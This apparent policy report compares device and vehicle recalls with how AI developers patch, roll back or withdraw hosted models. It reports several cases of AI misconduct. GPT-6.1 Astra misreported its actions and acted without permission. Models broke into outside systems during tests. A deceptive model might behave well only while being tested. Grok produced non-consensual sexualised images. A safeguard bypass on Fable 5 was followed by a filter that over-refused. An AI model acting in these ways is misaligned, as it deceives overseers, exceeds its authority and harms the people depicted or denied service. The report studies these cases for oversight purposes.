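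Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

School officials in Austin doubted that the update had worked. The school district told NHTSA about five incidents in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating its cars near schools when children were arriving and leaving.

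An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says that an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software correctly stopped the car, but the wider system also relied on a person, who gave the wrong answer. Testing the driving software alone wouldn't have found this fault.

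In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

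The regulator's figure may be less bad than it sounds. Waymo didn't deploy the faulty release widely until mid-September 2025, about two months before it finished the update. If NHTSA's count after the update covers a much longer period, most of the incidents could have come after the update even if their rate had halved. But a remedy that is supposed to have reached every car shouldn't leave a long list of new incidents, whatever the rate, and NHTSA is right to ask what caused them.

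### Floods, construction zones and police signals

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. The table shows all five since December 2025.

| Filed | Fault | Systems or vehicles | Incidents described | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Update, complete before filing |
| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | One empty car | Limits on where and when cars ran, with a permanent fix to follow |
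| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | Freeway limits, then an update by 29 June |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents | Freeway driving stopped, with a permanent fix to follow |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police directing traffic | 4,488 | Not in the reported figures | Update, complete before filing |

The flood recall began on 20 April, when an unoccupied taxi detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit and carried on at a lower speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. Like Avanos, Waymo first reduced what people could use the product for, but it could enforce the new limit itself instead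 of relying on users to read a letter.

The construction-zone fault was harder to fix. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

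A similar problem had returned by the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. California's motor vehicle department nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways, saying its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed its second freeway recall of the year.

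The June update did not remove the hazard, because there were still eleven entries in the autumn, when every affected car had it. There had been thirteen in the spring, but the similar counts can't establish that the update had little effect. The fleet had grown in between, so a fair comparison would need the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

Waymo also says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That comparison matters when a regulator decides whether to keep the taxis on the road, but it isn't an answer to a complaint about a particular fault, because a car can be safer than people overall and still behave dangerously around school buses. Waymo seems to accept this. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the December recall, and the company went ahead with the recall even though it believed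 its updated cars did better than people.

### What a recall added to the patch

Waymo finished the school bus update to its cars more than three weeks before it filed the recall, so the filing didn't repair anything. NHTSA still wanted a recall filing. Tanya Topka, who ran its defects office, had emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned "to file a recall for the fix".

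Waymo's recall filings are public, so anyone can read which software release introduced the fault, when the company first knew of an incident and when its committees met. Waymo also has to keep the record up to date, and it filed a revised version of the construction-zone report two weeks after the first. If it had issued only an ordinary patch, outsiders might have seen just release notes, or nothing.

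The law also set deadlines, but the one for reporting a defect is weaker than it looks because its five working days start when the company decides that it has a safety defect, not when the first incident happens. Waymo filed the school-bus report 79 days after the first event it later linked to the fault. Its school-bus, flood and construction-zone reports are dated six, eight and seven working days after its safety board decided on each recall, so either the company counts from a later step or it filed late. The 60-day deadline for notifying owners is easier to enforce because it starts with the filing. Tesla began notifying owners on the sixtieth day, 10 February 2024.

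The most valuable thing the recalls added was a check on the remedy. In a recall report, the company commits to a description of the fault and the repair, which gives a regulator specific claims to test. NHTSA opened its query about Tesla's remedy four and a half months after the recall, and its query about Waymo's after almost 11 months. That is slow for software that companies can change in days, but many device recalls get less scrutiny. FDA staff told GAO that they often don't read companies' progress reports.

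NHTSA could check the companies' corrections because it didn't depend entirely on them for evidence. It could test Tesla's warnings at its own test centre. The Austin school bus in the January incident carried cameras that film cars passing its stop arms, and the school district counted the violations and reported them. A regulator checking a chatbot's correction would have few such independent sources of evidence, so it would need the developer's logs or its own tests.

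## Where a model update or rollback differs from a device recall

Of the steps in a recall, only delivering the remedy is clearly simpler for a hosted model than for a device. Waymo can update its whole fleet without asking customers, and a chatbot company can change its product for a billion people just as easily. The other steps rely on serial numbers, customer lists and old units that investigators can examine, and an AI developer may have none of these.

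### Naming the faulty version

A recall notice has to identify the faulty products. US rules make this fairly easy for devices. Under eCFR's *Unique Device Identification*, a company must assign a new identifier when a change to a device results in a new version. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) extends this to medical software sold on its own, so a downloaded program has to convey its version number.

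The company that labels a device has some freedom to decide what counts as a new version, because the rule groups devices by specifications and performance "within limits set by the labeler". An AI developer with the same freedom could rewrite a chatbot's hidden instructions and keep the old name.

Businesses that connect their software to OpenAI's models can use a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which refers to one fixed version, or an alias, which points to whatever version OpenAI currently chooses. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company changed the model behind one alias, chat-latest, four times between June and November 2026. A complaint about chat-latest is therefore of little use to an investigator unless it includes the date.

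A model with a more specific name can also change without being renamed. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. Both models kept their names, although OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their own tests. In January 2026, OpenAI rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt in ChatGPT to make its personality more conversational, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. That month it also reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings and accidentally reduced it at a third, which took 25 days to restore.

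A recall notice that identifies an AI system only by its model can also warn too many people. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that worsened Claude Code, its programming assistant. None of them altered a model's weights. They affected Claude Code and two related products, but businesses that sent requests directly to the same models saw no difference. A notice that named only the model, Claude Opus 4.6, would have alarmed customers whose product was working normally. Each change also reached different users at different times, so a useful notice would have needed dates.

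Outsiders can sometimes detect a model change that a company hasn't announced. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and some services report these probabilities to customers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 access points at ten companies every hour for more than four months, and checked whether the average probabilities for the start of the reply had shifted. They found 37 likely changes at 29 access points. At the prices they used, monitoring one access point this way would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 or more for the older methods they tested.

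The method can't show a regulator what changed. New weights, a new system prompt and new hardware can all shift the probabilities, and a harmless change may look like a dangerous one. The method also needs the company's cooperation, since only 23 percent of the access points on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, returned the probabilities. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them.

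*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its replies alone. The method looks for inputs to which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two replies, because a tiny change in the model can then alter which reply is more likely. It works best when the customer can reduce the randomness of the replies, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow either. A regulator would therefore do better to require a log from the developer. The log would have to cover the whole AI system, including its instructions, filters and settings, and show when each combination was in use and for whom.

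### Why a hosted model isn't unsold stock

Correcting a hosted model that the public is already using, as in the GPT-4o rollback, isn't a stock recovery, even though the weights never left the developer's servers. Under eCFR's *Subpart A—General Provisions*, whether a correction counts as a stock recovery depends on whether the company has released any part of the affected lot.

The rules on device identifiers define a lot to include devices that share a software version. By that definition, a developer that gives a new version to one percent of its users has released part of a lot. Fixing a fault in that version is then no longer a stock recovery, which requires that no part of the lot has been released.

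OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is much closer to a stock recovery. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but halted the launch on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). No public user had come to rely on the model, so OpenAI had nobody to notify and nothing to replace.

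### Reaching the people affected

A company recalling a device gives the FDA a customer list that covers anyone who has received, bought or used it. For Avanos, this meant the hospitals that had its 721 machines. A similar list for ChatGPT would cover more than a billion people, some of whom use the service without logging in.

Unlike Avanos, a chatbot company can display a warning on the screen as soon as someone opens the product, without relying on a hospital to find a letter and attach it to a manual. But an on-screen warning misses people who have stopped using the chatbot, including those who stopped because it harmed them. It also comes too late for people who followed bad medical advice the week before. To reach them, the company would have to search old conversations for the advice and write to the users who received it, which it can do only if it has kept the conversations and knows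 who the users are.

Many people use a model through another company's product. In a device recall, according to eCFR's *Recall communications*, a wholesaler that receives a recall letter should follow the instructions and, where necessary, send the notice to its own customers. This works when every company in the chain knows what it has bought and sold.

AI customers often don't know which model version they are using. In *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a customer of the programming platform Replit asked whether its GPT-4o connection used a fixed version or an alias. The customer had heard that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o and couldn't tell whether a planned project would stop working. In *Clarification needed*, a developer who had received OpenAI's notice about GPT-5 mini asked whether only the dated version would disappear or the general name as well. OpenAI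 now lists both for shutdown on 11 December 2026. Routine retirements already cause this confusion, so an urgent safety notice that names one version could easily miss people who are using it.

OpenAI normally emails active business customers at least six months before it retires a generally available model. It gives at least three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. The company can move faster for safety or legal reasons. This exception is necessary because a dangerous model would otherwise stay in use for the full notice period.

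*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) suggests dividing customers into groups in advance, so that the developer can contact the most vulnerable first. The first group includes companies that run mental health or cybersecurity apps. Other commercial customers come next, and individual subscribers might just get an email and a public announcement. This order suits a fault that interrupts service. But with a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, some of the people in most danger would be individual users, so a developer would have to rank people by how much danger the fault puts them in as well as by account type.

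### Six ways to correct an AI system

O'Brien and colleagues wrote their framework at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, when few people had published anything on what to do after a model's release. At a Senate hearing shortly before it appeared, computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal had discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous models. The framework draws on how companies respond to cyberattacks. Under it, a developer prepares its tools and decides who may use them, monitors the model, acts when something goes wrong, then repairs the model and reviews what happened.

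The framework lists five groups of corrections:

- blocking certain users, or allowing only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model
- restricting features or capabilities, for instance by filtering answers
- prohibiting certain uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shutting the model down

Developers can combine these tools. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) kept the same basic list and added that developers need thresholds for acting and continuous records of what the model does. Both works are mainly about catastrophic risks, but the tools would also suit ordinary faults.

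The table rearranges the options by what the developer has to change, and adds changed instructions and rollbacks. The times are rough estimates for a hosted model, measured from when the developer has decided what to do.

| Correction | Likely time | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions | Minutes to hours | Any answer, because the model reads them before every request |
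| Add or tighten a filter | Hours to days | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Restrict a feature or a group of users | Minutes to hours, if the control already exists | Legitimate uses of that feature or by that group |
| Retrain the model | Days to months, with testing | Any behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to the fault |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours to about a day, if the old version is ready | Old faults return, and newer products may break |
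| Shut down | Minutes | Everything stops |

A developer could use a fast correction to contain a fault and a slower one to repair it. O'Brien and colleagues make the same distinction. If a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, the developer can close the account at once and later retrain the model so that nobody else gets such help. Waymo similarly kept its cars off roads likely to flood while its engineers worked on the software.

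### Quick fixes and their side effects

New instructions for a chatbot need testing, even though they look like the safest way to correct it because they are quick to write and easy to remove. Anthropic made one of its three changes to Claude Code because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep final responses under 100 words unless the task needed more, along with a tighter limit on comments between steps. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem, but in a broader set of tests run later, both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 scored 3 percent lower on one test with the instruction. Anthropic removed it after four days.

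The drop was small and affected code quality rather than anyone's safety, but it followed an instruction that was only about length. A safety instruction could have similar side effects. If a developer tells a chatbot to be more cautious about medication, it may also stop answering useful questions about doses, and a test for dangerous answers would count that as a success.

xAI's chatbot Grok began posting offensive replies on X in July 2025, after an update to other software accidentally gave it old instructions that xAI had retired. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. xAI then deleted the old instructions from its code and published the new ones. Chauvin and colleagues note that this was one of three incidents in 2025 in which Grok's users on X got an altered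 system prompt. xAI blamed the other two on rogue employees. None of the three incidents required a change to the model's weights, so a regulator that tracked only new models would have missed them all.

Grok is also the best evidence that restrictions can fail. By January 2026 people were using its image tools to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent. The company responded by limiting the tools to paying subscribers. According to Fortune (2026), this cut off most users and should, in theory, have made the rest easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune that this argument wasn't convincing because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. The restriction also didn't change the tool itself, which would still make the same pictures for anyone who paid.

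X later announced curbs on the images Grok would produce in public. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves, asking it to undress them or put them in provocative poses. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua's account of the test. In 31 cases the reporters had warned it that the person pictured was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to humiliate the person. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported the results on 3 February.

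The reporters were looking for failures, so their figures don't show how often ordinary users got such images. The figures also don show whether the curbs reduced the number, because there was no matching test from before the curbs. But a correction meant to stop a chatbot from undressing people in images has failed if the chatbot still does so in most attempts. The curbs covered Grok's public output, and the reporters got their images in private conversations with the chatbot, so a developer that corrects one way of using a model also has to check the others.

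### Why a retrained model needs full testing

Retraining can change the underlying behaviour that causes a fault, while an instruction or a filter leaves it in place. But the effects of retraining are much less predictable. Avanos could tell the FDA that it had changed only a label and that the Cortrak performed as before. A developer who retrains a model can't honestly say that the rest of its behaviour is unchanged without testing it, because the same weights produce every answer.

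In June 2025, OpenAI made a small update to o4-mini to improve the length of the model's answers. Within a week, its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which mark material that may break OpenAI's rules, and the company restored the previous version. The update would have passed a test of answer length alone.

GPT-6.1 Astra had side effects in more serious areas. It was less lazy than earlier models, but *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that it was worse in two other ways. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. The model became less honest about its work even as it became less lazy, although the two faults might seem likely to improve together.

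A developer that retrains a model to fix one fault should repeat all its safety tests as well as the test for that fault, and run them on the complete AI system. Anthropic found that its length instruction did harm when combined with other changes to the instructions, and a filter designed for the old model's answers may miss the new model's. O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers involved before a developer puts a dangerous model back into service. This testing takes time, which is another reason to have a temporary restriction ready.

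Some corrections need more work than others. After turning off a tool, the developer can concentrate on whatever used it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and plans to release riskier changes gradually. That is a reasonable standard for instructions, which are easy to test because the developer doesn't have to train anything first.

### What comes back in a rollback

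A rollback appears to avoid this testing, because the developer has already tested the old version and people have used it, but the developer also had reasons to replace that version. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored a model with some of the same flattery. If the company had to return GPT-6 Sol to the version it launched on 22 September, the image fault it fixed three days later would come back. The old version may also be vulnerable to tricks that users have discovered since the developer replaced it.

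Developers who roll back a model rarely restore the whole system exactly as it was. They may put the old weights behind the latest filters, or keep an instruction they wrote for the newer model, and that combination may never have been used before. The device rules sensibly let a company reuse a discontinued version's identifier only if it hasn't made a change that would require a new one. An AI developer that applied the same rule would give the restored system a new version number, and test it as a new version, unless all its parts matched the earlier one.

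A rollback can also break other companies' products. GPT-6 Astra introduced the ability to keep working while the customer's software runs a tool, and to accept users' corrections mid-response. A business that has built its product around these functions can't simply switch to an older model that lacks them. GPT-6.2 also handles earlier reasoning differently when a customer edits a conversation, and OpenAI recommends that customers change their software to suit it. Customers who make those changes might have to undo them after a rollback.

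Even a product that uses none of the newer model's new functions may work badly with the older model. Anthropic says that each of its models behaves slightly differently, and it began adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the launch. After a rollback, a customer that had adjusted its own product in the same way would have instructions tuned to the withdrawn model.

The Cortrak recall had no equivalent problem because a hospital could run an extra test before feeding a patient without changing anything else on the ward. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on a substitute with safety-critical customers before anything goes wrong. The substitute could be an older model, a competitor's model or a person. The customer would have to test the switch in advance, and the developer would have to keep the older model ready to run. OpenAI is due to retire the original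 GPT-5 from its business service on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, so an agreement that relied on it would soon need updating.

### Checking that the behaviour has gone

The device recall progress reports described in eCFR's *Recall status reports* mostly count notices and corrected products. The developer of a hosted model could report nearly perfect numbers within a day, because it can confirm that every server is running the new version.

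These figures measure how widely the remedy has been delivered, which would be enough if the remedy were certain to work, as when a company replaces a cracked part with a sound one. But a new model installed on every server may still give the same dangerous answer as the old one, though less often or in response to different prompts.

The developer can't rely on its own staff to notice, either. Another of the Claude Code changes was meant to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program remove reasoning again at every later step, so Claude lost its record of why it was doing things. The bug got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of the product. An unrelated experiment on the company's internal version and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning made the bug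 hard to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It has since said more of its staff will use exactly the version customers have.

A developer also needs a lot of tests to rule out a rare fault. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a fraction p of the conversations in which a user is planning suicide. If the developer runs n independent test conversations of this kind, the probability that none of them reveals the fault is

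(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, a developer has to run about 3 ÷ p tests, where p is the probability of a dangerous answer in each test. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning, the developer would need about 30,000 tests of such conversations. With only 1,000, the developer would have about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. About 1.8 million ChatGPT users may show these signs each week, and the fault would affect about 180 of them.

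Running 30,000 tests is practical for software, but making them realistic is harder because real users write in many languages, talk for weeks and don't phrase things as testers do. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a deceptive model might detect a test and behave well until it ends. The developer should therefore monitor real conversations after the correction, as OpenAI did when it caught the o4-mini fault, and compare the rate of dangerous answers with the rate before. A regulator would need access to both figures, because contacting users, as the FDA's effectiveness checks do, would show only that they had seen the notice.

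### Keeping the version that did the harm

After a device recall, investigators can usually still find an old unit. But when a developer replaces a faulty hosted model on its servers, the old version disappears from public use everywhere at once, and nobody outside the company can examine it again.

The eCFR's *Records of corrections and removals not required to be reported* requires a device company to describe the events behind even a correction too minor to report. A written description would be much less useful for a model, because investigators need the actual weights, instructions, filters and settings to repeat a harmful conversation. They also need the software that ran the model, because one of the Claude Code faults was in the program that managed the conversation.

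Even with the complete system, an investigator who repeats a request may not get the logged answer. Chauvin and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to words vary between identical requests because of the hardware and other users' requests processed at the same time. A different answer therefore doesn't prove that the log is false.

Developers keep some old models. When OpenAI shuts down a model, its standard service stops accepting requests for that model, but some businesses may be able to pay for dedicated access afterwards, which is possible only if the weights still exist. The instructions and filters used in a particular week are easier to lose, because developers change them often and may see no reason to save each version.

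O'Brien and colleagues list decommissioning as one option, in which the developer deletes a dangerous model and its associated data so that nobody can use or steal it. This would also destroy the evidence. That might be right for an extremely dangerous model, but in most cases a regulator should first require the developer to store a sealed copy of the complete system. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve a model's weights after an incident, but it would help investigators more if it also covered the instructions, filters and settings.

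### Open-weight models after a takedown

OpenAI lets some businesses train their own variants of its hosted models, and these variants stop working on the day it retires the original model. It has no such control over gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight models it released in August 2025 for people to run and customise on their own computers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable".

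Taking down published model weights doesn't remove the copies that other people have already downloaded. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of a family of models called WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day, explaining that it had accidentally skipped a toxicity test that the company required before release. Other people had already downloaded the files, and copies soon appeared under other accounts on Hugging Face, together with compressed versions that ran on ordinary computers. Microsoft hadn't found that the models were dangerous, but the takedown would have been no more effective if it had.

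Open weights make each step of a recall harder. A developer can identify exact copies of its file by a short digital fingerprint computed from the contents, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A modified version may have the original fault, a worse one or none, so someone would have to test it separately. A public warning may persuade some users to switch to a corrected model, but a person who wants the harmful behaviour will keep the old one.

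A recall could still reach many ordinary users. Many people use open-weight models through online services run by companies such as Nebius and Fireworks, both of which Chauvin and colleagues monitored. These companies could replace a faulty model for all their customers, and Hugging Face could remove the copies it finds. Private copies would remain, and they matter most when the danger is deliberate misuse. For a fault that users would want fixed, such as a tendency to give bad medical advice, correcting the popular services might prevent most of the damage.

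The developer of an open-weight model could quickly complete a recall by the FDA's standard, since it can't reasonably expect to recover any private copies. A regulator that used the FDA's terms would then list the recall as "completed" while thousands of copies remained in use, so it would also have to publish an estimate of how many were still in circulation. Investigators could at least use the surviving copies to examine the faulty weights without asking the developer for them.

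## Who can order a withdrawal, and what it costs users

A developer can switch off a hosted model within minutes, but few governments have a law that sets out when they may order this. The European Union has had an enforceable one since August 2026 but hasn't yet used it to remove a model. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department used an export rule in a way that made two of Anthropic's models unavailable to every user in the world. The best evidence of what users lose comes from OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which no regulator ordered.

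### What the European Commission can request

*Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, but only after a formal evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about large-scale harm, a condition that the recall clause doesn't repeat. Read literally, the article sets a lower threshold for recall, the harshest measure, than for risk reduction, though a provider would surely argue that a recall without an evaluation was neither necessary nor appropriate.

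The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently failing to comply with a request. Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales, so a company that expected to earn much more than that from a model might prefer to pay the fine, although it would presumably face another if it kept refusing.

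The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal. Recalling an AI system means getting it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use once deployers have it. (Deployers are mainly businesses and public bodies, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal purposes.) Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market while it is still in the supply chain. Both definitions cover AI systems, but Article 93 covers models, so lawyers will have to adapt them. The most likely reading is that a provider withdraws a hosted model by closing it to new customers and recalls it by switching it off for existing ones.

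The European definition of a recall is much narrower than the FDA's. Under it, Avanos's new label and retired software feature would be measures to reduce a risk rather than a recall.

The European Commission would normally take several steps before asking for a recall. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice. If those aren't enough, its AI Office can demand documents and then access to the model for an evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that EU legislators designed these powers to escalate. The office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers commitments at that stage, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

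Under a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), evaluators can ask for a model's weights and for the same access as the company's own staff. They can also make the company turn off any logging that would record what they looked at. The company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, and it can ask to see the Commission's file.

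If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This power is the nearest European equivalent of the FDA's order to stop distributing a device. But the Commission needs at least a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the AI Act, so it might not be able to act against a dangerous model whose provider had followed the rules.

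### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first move was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies by late August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. They followed a summer in which OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public, according to Euronext.

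The two companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

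Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question of models that escape from testing as unsettled.

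Even if the Commission wins that argument, a recall would be an odd remedy, because taking a model off sale doesn't change how its developer contains the next one in the laboratory. A binding commitment about the security of test environments would address the fault more directly, and Article 93 allows for one.

### What American law provides and lacks

No federal statute gives an agency a general power to recall AI systems. The FDA can act when the AI is part of a medical device, and NHTSA can act when it is part of a car. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes used its consumer-protection powers to make companies destroy models in settlements. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. Deletion is as final as any recall, but the case was about how the company had obtained and kept data, not whether the models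 had hurt anyone.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers may show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The framework covers early access, and the government can't use it to recall a model that a company has already released.

Neither California's nor New York's incident-reporting law lets an official order a model off the market. A state attorney general could seek an injunction under ordinary consumer law, but the state would have to prove its case in court, and the order might protect only that state's residents. The two House bills would fill the gap in federal law for the largest systems, but they date from July 2026, after the Commerce Department decided to act in June.

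### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations for cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

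The order left American citizens free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers that evening. Its other models kept working.

The government had learned of a technique, found by researchers at Amazon, for bypassing some of Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that a narrow bypass shouldn't be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company added that it supports government power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

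Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including competitors' models, could find the same software flaws. If so, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but a regulator should make the same comparison before withdrawing any widely used model.

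There is a reasonable case for the government's decision. Mythos 5 was, by Anthropic's own account, better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. An official who learned that someone had partly bypassed those safeguards might not want to wait for a worse breach. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He attributed the risk assessment to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But no public account of the government's tests is as detailed as the one of Anthropic's.

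On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

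In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

The technical fix was a new filter. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days of the model's return on 1 July, some users complained that it was worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

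In the FDA's vocabulary, the new filter was a correction, and the suspension was a way to contain the hazard while Anthropic prepared the filter. Anthropic might have contained it as well by sending every cybersecurity request to the older model for a few weeks and leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. A defender of the order could answer that the technique worked by getting past a filter, so officials had no reason to trust another filter until somebody had tested it. That is a good argument for a short pause, but a weaker one for withholding the model for 18 days from people who used it to write essays.

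### How the order compares with an FDA recall order

The FDA's procedure for ordering a recall gives a company several protections that Anthropic didn't have.

| | FDA recall order | Commerce order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models; control of emerging technology |
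| Evidence | The FDA states the grounds for its finding and lists the recall publicly | No specific reason in the letter and no published evaluation |
| Notice | A chance to consult before the first order | Effective on receipt |
| Hearing | Available after the first order, ordinarily within ten working days | None offered in the published accounts |
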